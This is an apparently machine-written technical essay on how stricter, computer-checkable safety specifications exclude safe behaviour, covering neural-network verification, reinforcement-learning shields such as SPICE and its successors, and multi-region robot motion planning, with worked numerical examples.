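# The price of tractable conservative approximations in safety specifications

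## What it means to make a safety rule stricter so that a computer can check it

A safety specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It might require that a delivery drone never touch a building, or that an image classifier give the same answer when a few pixels change slightly. Engineers put such statements in mathematical form so that a computer can check them, either before the system goes into service or at every step while it runs. Often the exact check would take far too long, and for some systems no general method of checking exists. Engineers then strengthen the specification by replacing it with a stricter one that implies it and that a computer can check. Whatever satisfies the stricter specification also satisfies the original, so the safety guarantee still holds. But the stricter specification also excludes some safe behaviour, and the useful part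 of what it excludes is the price of the approximation.

### Safe sets, sound methods and false alarms

A specification's safe set is the set of states or outputs it permits. In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Cousot pictures every possible run of a program as a curve over time and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. No algorithm can compute all the runs of an arbitrary program, so an analyser computes a larger set that is simpler to represent and certain to contain them. If this larger set avoids the forbidden zone, the real runs do too.

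A method of this kind is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe behaviour safe. It is also incomplete, because it sometimes fails to prove a safe behaviour safe. This happens when the larger set includes forbidden points that no real run reaches, and Cousot calls the result a false alarm. Every automatic sound method for programs in general raises false alarms on infinitely many harmless programs. Ordinary testing, by contrast, can miss a real error because it checks only some of the runs.

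### Why exact checking is often out of reach

A trained neural network is fixed and finite, so the main obstacle to checking it is time. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which are active when they pass a positive number through unchanged and inactive when they turn a negative one into zero. Once a verifier assumes a state for every ReLU, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard software can quickly determine whether a forbidden output is possible. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to try.

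In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can each be active or inactive, giving more than 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their algorithm splits into cases only when it has to, and it proved several properties of these networks exactly, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Exact checking is therefore sometimes possible, but Katz and colleagues could not offer any assurance that it would stay possible on other networks, because deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check once found, and no known method solves every large one quickly.

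The proof builds logical operations out of ReLUs. A single ReLU is enough for "or". If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining such operations turns a large class of logical puzzles into questions about a network, so a fast exact verifier would also solve all those puzzles quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired some flaws in the original argument and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer and a single output.

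The number of cases grows in the same way when a rule allows alternatives at every time step. If a robot must be in zone A or zone B at each step, one step gives two cases, twenty steps give 2²⁰, a little over a million, and each further ten steps multiply the number by about a thousand. Clever algorithms avoid examining most of these cases on most problems, as Reluplex did, but a designer who needs an answer within a fraction of a second cannot count on that.

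### Two sides to strengthen

The specification holds when the set B of behaviours that the system can produce lies inside the set S of safe behaviours. A verifier may enlarge B to a simpler set B′, shrink S to a simpler set S′, or do both, and then check whether B′ lies inside S′. If it does, then B ⊆ B′ ⊆ S′ ⊆ S, so the original specification holds.

Enlarging the set of predicted behaviours has the same effect as shrinking the set of states the rule counts as safe. Suppose a robot must stop before a line 10 metres away, and the only formula fast enough to use overestimates its stopping point by half a metre. Checking that estimate against the line at 10 metres gives the same result as checking the true stopping point against a line at 9.5 metres. Either way, a robot that would really stop at 9.7 metres fails. Both methods strengthen the rule, and three operations account for much of the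 strengthening done in practice.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity separately. To subtract one interval from another, it takes the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second as the new lowest value, and the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second as the new highest. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or anything from −1 to 1, because it keeps the range of x but not the fact that both terms are the same x. Daumas, Lester and Muñoz (2007), in *Verified Real Number Calculations*, call this the dependency effect. For the same reason, plain interval arithmetic cannot confirm that 2x is at least x on this range.

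More computation can recover some of the lost precision. The product x(1 − x) never exceeds 1/4 when x lies between 0 and 1, but simple interval arithmetic only proves that it is at most 1. Daumas and colleagues proved a limit of 9/32, close to the true maximum, by cutting the range into 16 pieces and bounding each one separately. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, so cutting the range of each of five variables into 16 pieces produces more than a million boxes.

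In **convex relaxation**, a verifier replaces a non-convex set of possible values with a convex set that contains it, because convex sets are comparatively easy to optimise over. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, if a valve is always either shut (0) or open (1), the smallest convex set containing both positions is the whole range from 0 to 1. If the specification forbids half-open positions, the relaxed model violates it even though the real valve complies. Neural network verifiers treat the kink in each ReLU in a similar way.

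**Single-region restriction.** An L-shaped corridor has two arms, each 10 metres long and 2 metres wide, that share a square at the corner. Each arm is convex, but the whole L is not. The intended rule requires a robot to be in one arm or the other at every moment. The restricted rule requires it to stay in the same arm throughout, which swaps the order of the "and" over moments and the "or" over arms. A planner then doesn't have to consider which arm the robot is in at each step, but the robot can't turn the corner.

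### Shields

A verifier checks a system before it runs, while a shield checks each proposed action during the run and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields for programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. These shields either replace a bad action after the program has chosen it or give the program a list of permitted actions beforehand.

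To find the permitted actions, an algorithm starts from the crash states and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if the surroundings could eventually force a crash from there, whatever the program did. An action is permitted if it keeps the program out of the dangerous states. On a finite map of states, this takes time proportional to the size of the map, though a realistic map may be enormous. The guarantee holds only as far as the map is accurate, so a shield doesn't protect against a hazard that its designers left out.

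### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A shielded system may do less than an unrestricted one for three reasons. The first is the intended rule itself, which would limit the system even with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing. For example, a drone that may not fly through a building has to fly round it. The second is that nobody knows certain facts, such as when the next gust will blow. The third is that the computer checks a stricter rule than the intended one, and only the loss from this third reason is the price of approximation.

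In an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone had to deliver a package across a grid of buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. The shields capped the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps at 0, 3 or 5 per cent. With no shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With the 3 and 5 per cent shields, it still flew between them but kept slightly farther from the walls. With the zero-risk shield, it flew all the way round them and earned a lower reward.

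The drone takes that detour because its shield accepts no risk and it can't predict the wind. If it could foresee each gust, it might use the gap safely. The detour can occur even without a conservative approximation, since a step-by-step calculation can give the crash risk directly on a grid this small. Shields don't always reduce performance overall. The drones with the 3 and 5 per cent shields learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded one because they wasted less time on crashes.

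When the map is too large to calculate the risk exactly, Könighofer and colleagues require the approximation to be an upper bound. If an action has a true risk of 2 per cent and an upper bound of 4 per cent, a shield with a 3 per cent limit blocks it, even though the true risk is below the limit.

Some cases are harder to classify. A designer can treat the wind as an opponent that always blows the worst way. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this may be overly conservative because it gives rare events the same weight as common ones. The resulting loss comes from real uncertainty if nobody has the data to estimate probabilities, but from approximation if the designer has the data and discards it to simplify the computation. The distinction matters because better sensors can reduce the loss from uncertainty, while the loss from a crude bound requires a sharper algorithm. Any loss due to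 the intended rule itself falls only if someone decides to accept more risk.

### Measuring the price

The most direct measure of a stricter rule's effect is volume, the share of the safe set that the rule still permits. In the L-shaped corridor, the two arms together cover 36 square metres and one arm covers 20, so a rule that permits only that arm keeps 56 per cent of the floor. This percentage overstates how useful the rule is, because volume doesn't account for which states matter, and the rule prevents every delivery from one end of the L to the other.

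Lost reward or lost accuracy is closer to what users care about. For a robot, it is the difference between the best performance under the intended rule and the best under the stricter one. For a classifier, the two relevant measures are standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs it labels correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share for which a proof shows that the label stays correct under every permitted perturbation. Comparing against a system with no rule is easier, but it combines the three losses.

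The intervention rate is the share of steps at which a shield changes the proposed action. Engineers can read it off a log, but it can overstate or understate how much the shield restricts safe behavior. It includes interventions that prevented real accidents, and it falls towards zero once a learning program stops proposing the blocked actions, even if those actions were safe and useful.

For a verifier, the natural measure is the number of safe systems it rejects, which Cousot calls false alarms. This number is hard to find because identifying the safe systems among those rejected requires the exact check, which takes too much computation. Researchers can either study problems small enough to solve exactly or estimate a range for the number of false alarms. Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 inputs safe and an extensive search finds real violations for 25 of the others. The remaining 15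 are undecided, so there are between 0 and 15 false alarms.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this style of assurance to powerful AI systems. The scheme has three parts: a safety specification, a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a proof or a numerical bound on the risk. By definition, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. No readable model predicts human behaviour well, so the paper suggests listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for each. This enlarges B, and the wider the set, the fewer AI systems will pass.

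Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss shrinking S through "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such a condition could rule out much of an AI's useful work, since most jobs worth giving to an AI involve changing something. A more detailed world model would permit finer rules, but they acknowledge that a more abstract model can be easier to verify, though less accurate. At their most ambitious, they envisage world models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and describes such models as still challenging to construct.

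Dalrymple led a British programme in this spirit, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for fine-tuning specialised models went to verification tools instead. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Better tools could make approximations tighter, as the 16 pieces did for x(1 − x), but they don't make the hardest cases any easier.

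### What is lost, and what people do about it

Any safeguard built on a stricter rule raises the questions of how much useful behaviour it excludes that the intended rule would have allowed, and how people will respond to it. They may weaken the safeguard by loosening its rule or parameters while leaving it switched on. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot exist where no action counts as safe, and that the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements if possible. People may also bypass a safeguard by switching it off or working around it. Either response may recover the behaviour that the stricter rule excluded, but may also let through behaviour that the intended rule was meant to prevent.

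## SPICE: a robot shield that must stay inside one safe region

A robot that learns by trial and error must act before it knows what is dangerous, so it needs a shield most while it is still learning. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a shield for this stage called SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration). SPICE uses interval bounds, replaces a curved set with a convex one, and restricts the robot to one safe region. Its calculations are simple enough to follow by hand.

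SPICE starts with no description of the robot's surroundings. In the first round of training, the robot acts at random with no shield, so the guarantee doesn't cover this round. SPICE uses the results to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The learning program then practises mostly inside this model, with 70 simulated episodes for every 10 real ones. During the real episodes, the shield checks every action, and the new data improve the model.

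An action counts as safe if some sequence of follow-up actions would keep the robot out of unsafe states for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Anderson and colleagues used a horizon of five in their main experiments.

### Working backwards from the rule

SPICE finds the safe actions by computing weakest preconditions, a method that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set out in 1976 for reasoning about programs. A precondition is a condition on a program's input that guarantees something about its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be greater than 0, the condition x > 5 guarantees this but excludes inputs such as 2 that would also work. The weakest precondition is x > −1, which admits every input that works. The method itself therefore rules out no safe actions. In SPICE the "program" is the model of the robot's surroundings, and some safe actions are ruled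 out because SPICE simplifies that model and the safety rule.

Weakest preconditions take too long to compute for a complicated model such as a neural network. SPICE replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current state and the proposed action:

next state = A · state + B · action + c + Δ

Here A and B are matrices, c is a fixed vector, and Δ is an unknown error. Each component of Δ lies within its own interval, from −ε to ε. If the original model is curved, the linear formula and its error band form a convex set that contains the nearby part of the curve.

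The band has to widen quickly as the robot moves away from the starting point. For example, the tangent to the curve x² at x = 0.5 is the line x − 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the curve is at most 0.0625 above this line, but between 0 and 1 the gap reaches 0.25, so doubling the range quadruples the maximum error. The curve also never goes below the line, so a band that extends equally far on both sides includes values that can't occur.

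SPICE substitutes the formula for the next state into a limit on that state, which gives a limit on the current state and action. For the unknown error, SPICE uses whichever end of the interval makes the limit hardest to meet. The result is another linear inequality, so SPICE can repeat the substitution one step at a time, from the end of the horizon back to the start. The only unknowns left are then the planned actions.

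### A car near the speed limit

Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car travelling at speed 0.9 where the limit is 1. At each step an acceleration of a adds 0.1a to the speed, and noise adds or subtracts up to 0.01. With a horizon of two, the speed must be at most 1 after each of the next two steps.

In the worst case, the speed after one step is 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01, so a₀ can be at most 0.9. After two steps the noise may have added 0.02, and the worst-case speed is 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁, so a₀ + a₁ can be at most 0.8.

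Suppose the learning program proposes a₀ = 1. The shield finds the permitted pair of actions whose first action is closest to the proposal by minimising (a₀ − 1)² subject to the two inequalities. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The second action doesn't appear in (a₀ − 1)² because the shield only has to show that a safe one exists.

The paper's answer is 0.8, which is correct if a₁ cannot be negative, meaning the car can coast but not brake. If the car can brake, the answer is 0.9, since it can then choose a₁ = −0.1. Without noise, the inequalities would be a₀ ≤ 1 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 1, and the shield would not change the proposed action of 1.

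The noise in this example is real, so the lost acceleration is due to uncertainty. If the 0.01 were instead the error of a linear approximation, the approximation would cause the same loss, because SPICE's calculation treats the two kinds of error identically.

Some loss also arises because the shield checks a plan fixed in advance. For example, a robot might have to stay within 1.5 centimetres of a line while each step pushes it up to 1 centimetre off course. If it measures and corrects its position at every step, it never strays more than 1 centimetre. But the errors in a fixed two-step plan can total 2 centimetres, so no such plan passes the check.

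### Swapping "and" with "or"

Unlike the car, whose safe speeds form one convex set, a robot that has to get around an obstacle has a non-convex safe set, which SPICE describes as several convex regions. With N regions and H steps, there are N^H ways to assign a region to each step, which Anderson and colleagues considered too many to handle. As in the L-shaped corridor, they replaced the requirement that the robot be in some safe region at each step with the stricter requirement that it stay in one region for the whole horizon. This leaves only N cases, so with ten regions and five steps, the number falls from 100,000 to 10. SPICE solves one quadratic program per region and uses the solution closest to the proposed action.

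A small example from the paper shows what the swapped rule disallows. A robot moves on a plane, and the safe set is x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1, so only the upper-left area is forbidden. At each step, the robot's position changes by 0.1 times its velocity, and its velocity changes by 0.1 times its acceleration.

Suppose the robot starts at (1.7, 0.85), moving right at speed 2 and up at speed 1, with a proposed acceleration of zero. It will reach (1.9, 0.95) and then (2.1, 1.05). Both points are safe, because y is below 1 at the first and x is above 2 at the second. The straight line between them is also safe, although it passes through the corner of the forbidden area.

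With a horizon of two, the shield blocks this path. The robot can't keep x at 2 or above for both steps, because acceleration takes a step to affect position and x will be 1.9 after the first step. To keep y at 1 or below for both steps, the vertical acceleration a must satisfy 0.85 + 0.2 + 0.01a ≤ 1, so a ≤ −5. The shield therefore replaces an acceleration of zero with one of −5, which halves the robot's upward speed in a single step.

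The restriction applies only to the next two positions. After the braking step, the robot is at (1.9, 0.95) and its next two positions both have x above 2, so the shield lets it continue without further braking. In this example, the approximation makes the robot brake hard once when it doesn't need to.

The approximation does more harm if the robot can't brake that hard. With a maximum braking acceleration of 1, neither region gives a solution, even though the proposed action was safe. SPICE then switches to a simple backup controller, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge cannot always guarantee safety. Checking all four ways of assigning the two regions to the two steps would have avoided this and, with so few combinations, would take very little computing.

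### Why overlapping regions help

The two regions in this example overlap where x is at least 2 and y is at most 1. A robot can obey the stricter rule in one region until it enters the overlap, and then obey it in the other. If the robot had started slightly lower, at (1.7, 0.75), it would have passed through (1.9, 0.85), (2.1, 0.95) and (2.3, 1.05). The first two of these three points have y below 1 and the last two have x above 2, so the shield would never have intervened.

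Longer horizons require larger overlaps. A robot that holds a steady course and can't brake has to spend at least H − 1 consecutive steps in the overlap, which is one step for a horizon of two and four for a horizon of five. In the corner example, such a robot at x = 1.7 would have to start at a height of 0.8 or below with a horizon of two, and 0.5 or below with a horizon of five. A robot with strong brakes needs less overlap because the shield requires only one safe continuation, and being able to stop short of the boundary counts as one even if the robot never stops.

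Anderson and colleagues argue that in practice regions usually either overlap or can be made to. If two regions don't touch, the robot can't cross safely between them under any rule. If they share a full edge or, in higher dimensions, a full face, the designer can add a bridging region. For two square rooms side by side, the bridge could be a diamond whose corners are the ends of the shared edge and the centres of the rooms. This diamond lies within the original safe set, overlaps both rooms, and adds only one more quadratic program. If the regions meet only at a point, the robot would have to pass arbitrarily close to danger, which no machine with any noise could do reliably.

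This argument shows that a crossing usually exists, but gives less information about how much the crossing hinders the robot. The robot may have to slow down or take a wider turn to stay in the overlap long enough, and a narrow overlap may be hard to enter at speed.

### Results on ten tasks

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other systems on ten simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control, balancing a pendulum and steering around obstacles. They trained each system from nine random starting points, for up to 48 hours each. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) learns to limit violations without a shield or a model of its surroundings. CSC-MBPO differs from SPICE only in its shield, which replaces SPICE's calculation with a neural network that estimates the long-term danger of an action, and draws new actions until one passes.

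The following table gives the number of safety violations during training on eight of the tasks. None of the systems had any violations on the other two.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
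| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

On average, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 73 per cent fewer than CSC-MBPO. These averages are geometric means of the ratios on each task, so a few very large ratios can strongly affect them. Almost all of the advantage over CSC-MBPO comes from the mountain car and the first obstacle task. On the other six tasks, the geometric mean reduction is only about 8 per cent, and SPICE did worse on three. In total, SPICE had 66 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 44 per cent fewer than CSC-MBPO.

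On most tasks, SPICE earned almost as much reward as CPO and about the same as CSC-MBPO. Anderson and colleagues describe the loss of reward as relatively modest.

They suggest two reasons why SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on three tasks. The linear approximation can be inaccurate, and SPICE looks only five steps ahead, while a neural network can learn to recognise actions that lead to violations much later.

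Extending the horizon didn't solve the second problem. With a horizon of one, the robot easily reached states with no safe action left. But on several tasks, including cruise control and mountain car, very long horizons also increased violations. The model's errors accumulate with each step, so the shield has to allow for a wider range of outcomes. This makes the rule stricter, until no plan satisfies it and the backup controller takes over.

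### How often the shield intervenes

Anderson and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much reward SPICE loses compared with the best safe policy. One term is proportional to the intervention rate, and others depend on the model's accuracy. The limit doesn't separate necessary interventions from needless ones.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (2024), Wang and Zhu measured how often SPICE intervened and compared it with their own shield, VELM. VELM searches for a formula built from arithmetic, sines and cosines to describe the robot's motion, instead of using a local linear approximation. It then finds a simple controller that it can prove safe under this formula for the whole task, and confines the learning program to the states that this controller could reach.

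SPICE changed the proposed action on 78 per cent of steps in cruise control, against 23 per cent for VELM. The rates were 70 and 11 per cent in the first obstacle task, and 44 and 17 per cent in car racing. VELM still had 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps overall, so SPICE's extra interventions did not make it safer than VELM. On the pendulum, SPICE almost never intervened, even though it had many violations there. Wang and Zhu blame the linear approximation for both the needless and the missing interventions.

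VELM also applies a rule stricter than the intended one, since its simple controller may never reach many of the safe states. Its results show that a strict rule based on an accurate model can interfere less than one based on a poor model.

### Successors that loosen the rule

Greg Anderson, who co-wrote the SPICE paper, helped develop two later shields. *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced Sparkd, which makes the linear model more accurate by adding quantities to the state. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². The second formula isn't linear, but if the model also tracks z = x², then z becomes 0.81z and y becomes 0.5y + z, so all three formulas are linear. Sparkd uses a neural network to find useful quantities to add.

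Sparkd keeps SPICE's swap of "and" and "or", but weakens the rule when the strict version has no solution. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that the strict version can have no solution even when a safe first action exists, and that SPICE would then use its backup controller unnecessarily. Sparkd may break the limits on later steps, at a very high penalty, as long as its immediate action meets the limits for the next step.

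In the corner example with weak brakes, a robot using Sparkd's method would brake as hard as possible and reach (1.9, 0.95), where the x ≥ 2 region gives a solution. This weaker rule allows a safe path that SPICE would have rejected. But the guarantee then covers only the next step, and the rule could also let a robot continue towards a real dead end.

In their tests, Sparkd averaged 14 violations in cruise control and 87 on the pendulum, compared with 74 and 494 for SPICE. In car racing, SPICE had none and Sparkd averaged 0.5. These counts aren't comparable with those in the table, because the training length and the treatment of violations differed from the original SPICE experiments. SPICE failed completely on two simulated walking robots with 11 and 17 state variables, where Sparkd had fewer violations than any other system tested.

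Sparkd earned less reward than some less safe methods in cruise control and car racing. Part of the gap in car racing is misleading, because the robot loses points at every step until it finishes and a violation ends the episode. Two of the competing methods therefore scored better by crashing early.

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) presents the other successor, RAMPS. It plans up to five steps ahead, and if no plan is safe for that long, it uses the longest horizon for which a safe plan exists. This also weakens the safety requirement, with the horizon chosen again at each step. On the walking robots, RAMPS used its backup controller on fewer than 2 per cent of steps.

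RAMPS also directly measures the drawbacks of a loose approximation, because Ambadkar and colleagues ran the same shield with two models. On the simulated cheetah, a simple linear model led to 7 violations and a more accurate model with extra quantities led to 26. But the simple model needed a wider error margin, so the shield made larger changes to the robot's actions and the robot earned less reward. Removing the margin altogether led to continuous violations.

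### The unmeasured cost of staying in one region

None of these experiments measures how much SPICE loses by being restricted to a single region. CPO, CSC-MBPO and VELM differ from SPICE in much more than this restriction. Sparkd has the same restriction, and the RAMPS shield works with a single convex region, so the restriction doesn't apply. Comparing horizons doesn't isolate the effect either. The restriction changes nothing at a horizon of one, but a longer horizon also brings more accumulated error.

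The intervention rates show that the restriction can't be the main problem everywhere. In cruise control the safe set is already a single region, in which the car stays behind the one in front, so the swap has no effect. SPICE still intervened on 78 per cent of steps. The rate was the same in another of Wang and Zhu's tasks, in which a cart swings a pole while both stay within fixed limits. That safe set is also a single region.

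The obstacle tasks are harder to interpret. In the first, the obstacle is to the side of the shortest route, and SPICE had only 2 violations. In the second and in car racing, the robot has to go round the obstacle, and SPICE did worse than CSC-MBPO on both. One would expect this if the single-region rule often left the shield without a solution near corners. But SPICE also did worse in cruise control, where the rule can't be responsible, and the differences on the two obstacle tasks were only 5 and 12 per cent.

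A more direct test would check recorded decisions against every way of assigning safe regions to steps. The car-racing obstacle is a square, so the safe set consists of four overlapping regions: left of it, right of it, above it and below it. Over five steps there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible assignments, compared with 4 under SPICE's rule. Ambadkar and colleagues report that the RAMPS shield takes 0.23 to 0.40 milliseconds per step. If each quadratic program took about that long, solving all 1,024 would take about 0.24 to 0.41 seconds. That is too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second, but fast enough to check a sample of decisions afterwards. The share of proposed actions that pass the full check but fail SPICE's would show how often the single-region restriction blocks an action that the rest of the method would have allowed.

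## Robot motion through several safe regions: fixing one or choosing among them

The SPICE experiments do not settle how much a robot loses when its shield holds it in one safe region at a time. Motion-planning research offers better evidence, because planners also have to choose among regions, and several papers compare ways of choosing. The planners cover the robot's free space with convex cells, such as overlapping boxes between buildings. A path is safe if every point on it lies in at least one cell.

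There are three common ways to handle this "at least one" condition. A planner can fix the sequence of cells before it computes the path, a shield can choose a cell at every step, or an optimiser can choose the cells and the path together.

### Fixing the cells in advance

A safe corridor is a sequence of overlapping cells that leads from the start to the goal. The planner usually finds a rough path first, builds cells around it, and assigns each piece of the final path to one cell. A corridor is less restrictive than SPICE's rule because the robot can move from cell to cell, but the robot still can't leave the sequence.

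Fixing the sequence of cells makes the remaining problem easy. *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) explains that, for the shortest path, the planner only has to place one waypoint in each overlap between consecutive cells. It joins the waypoints with straight lines, and each line stays inside its cell because the cell is convex.

Smooth paths take more work to compute. The planner in *Fast Path Planning Through Large Collections of Safe Boxes* (Marcucci, Nobel and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short path made of straight lines and fixes the sequence of boxes it crosses. It then alternates between improving the shape of the curve and improving the time spent in each box. Each step takes time proportional to the number of boxes on the path. In a simulated village of 10,150 boxes, the planner took about 8 seconds to find a drone's path through 135 of them,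 after 101 seconds of preparation.

This planner finds a path whenever the boxes contain one, even with the sequence of boxes fixed, because the robot could always follow the straight lines and stop at each corner. This may not hold for a robot that starts at speed and brakes slowly. Marcucci and colleagues name the fixed sequence as the main reason their paths can fall short of the best, because the planner chooses boxes that make the path short even when the user wants it smooth.

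*Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a planner can choose the wrong cells. A robot has to cross a square area with obstacles, and its horizontal and vertical speeds are each limited to 1. The shortest path is 10.96 units long and runs almost entirely horizontally or vertically, so the robot can hardly exceed a speed of 1. The fastest path goes round the other side of the central obstacle, where the robot can move diagonally at up to √2, and takes 10.60 units of time. A corridor around the shortest path excludes this route, but the loss is small. The robot can travel at a speed of 1 in any direction, so the shortest path takes at most 10.96 units of time, which is 3.4 per cent longer than the fastest.

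### Picking a cell at every step

A shield has to respond to each proposed action as it comes, so it may not have a planned path to build a corridor around. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026), in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, describe a shield that picks a convex region afresh at every step. It uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The shield requires

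h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If h is the distance to a wall and γ is 0.2, a robot 1 metre from the wall must still be at least 0.8 metres away after the next step. The margin can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

This condition is convex for a robot with linear dynamics and a single flat wall, but non-convex for an obstacle with several faces. A robot is clear of a square if it is left of, right of, above or below it, so h is the largest of four margins. Paredes Salazar and colleagues find the face with the largest margin at the current state and apply the condition to that face alone. This leaves one linear inequality per obstacle, and a small quadratic program finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

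Suppose a square obstacle extends from −1 to 1 in both directions, and a robot at (−1.5, 1.42) is commanded to move 0.2 to the right, across the top. Its margin is 0.5 on the left and 0.42 above. With γ at 0.2, the largest margin after the step must be at least 0.4. The proposed move meets this condition, because the margin above stays at 0.42. But the shield has selected the left face, where the margin would fall to 0.3, so it shortens the move to 0.1. At the new position, (−1.4, 1.42), the margin above is the largest, so the shield selects the top face and the robot can cross freely.

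The robot has to stay in the selected region until the selection changes. Paredes Salazar and colleagues prove that switching never breaks the safety guarantee, but the switch may not happen. A robot heading straight for the middle of the left face slows down and stops there, because nothing pushes it sideways. A shield that kept all four alternatives but had only a one-step lookahead would usually leave the robot there too, so the short lookahead causes the problem, not the selection.

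### The older condition and why it trapped robots

An earlier method by the same three researchers puts the margins for all the faces into a matrix and limits how much the whole matrix can fall in one step. For a polygon, this means no face's margin may fall by more than γ times the largest margin. For the face with the largest margin, this is exactly the new shield's condition. The older method adds a similar limit for every other face, so in every state it permits only actions that the new condition also permits.

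The extra limits restrict the robot most when it is close to an obstacle. Suppose the robot is at (−1.05, 0), just to the left of the square. The largest margin is 0.05, so no margin may fall by more than 0.01. Moving left raises the left margin but lowers the right one by the same amount, and moving up lowers the margin below. The robot can therefore move at most 0.01 left, right, up or down, even though moving left would take it away from the obstacle. If it reaches the boundary, it can't move at all.

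Paredes Salazar and colleagues report that the older condition can trap a robot in practice, and they loosened it before testing it. Their version lets each margin fall further, by a constant c times the difference between that margin and the largest one. If c is 0.05, the robot at (−1.05, 0) can move 0.0625 up or down and 0.115 away from the obstacle, but still only 0.01 towards it. The looser condition is just as safe, because the limit for the face with the largest margin stays the same.

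### A difference of centimetres

In the simulation, a robot travelled from (0, 0) to (8, 8) metres, past a pentagon and a curved obstacle. It received a new acceleration command every 10 milliseconds. Both shields kept it safe, and the two paths differed by an average of 2.8 centimetres horizontally and 4.4 centimetres vertically.

The new shield took 1.9 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 92 for the loosened older one. Only the new shield's average fits within the 10-millisecond step, though its slowest step took 55 milliseconds. The older condition leads to a harder kind of optimisation problem when the obstacle is curved. But the two shields also ran on different solvers, so Paredes Salazar and colleagues caution that the ratio of their times doesn't isolate the effect of the condition.

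The small difference between the paths is consistent with the proof that the older condition is at least as strict. The proof compares the actions that the two conditions permit from the same state, but it doesn't show how often a robot would try an action that only one permits. The simulation also used the loosened version, and a robot trapped by the original might never have arrived. No shield in the simulation kept all the alternatives open, so the results don't measure how much is lost by selecting one face.

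The safety guarantee assumes that a permitted action always exists, but Paredes Salazar and colleagues do not prove this for several obstacles. The assumption can fail even with one obstacle. In SPICE's corner example, the robot at (1.9, 0.95) satisfies only y ≤ 1, so the new shield would select that region and find no permitted action, although the robot's next position is safe. Limits on acceleration make such failures more likely. In the simulation the shield could command any acceleration, but moving a robot 1 centimetre off its course within 10 milliseconds takes an acceleration of 200 metres per second squared, about 20 times that of gravity.

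### Paying in computation instead

Li, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints*, keep all the alternatives, which requires more computation. As in the shields of Könighofer and colleagues, an algorithm first works backwards to find the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Here these states form a collection of convex pieces. If the robot's model is accurate and the algorithm has worked back far enough, a robot outside all the pieces always has an action that keeps it outside them.

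At each step, the shield must keep the next state beyond at least one face of every piece. It gives each face a variable that is 1 if the state must lie beyond that face and 0 if the requirement is dropped. For each piece, one variable must equal 1. Any action that avoids all the pieces satisfies these conditions for some choice of variables, so the shield blocks no action needlessly.

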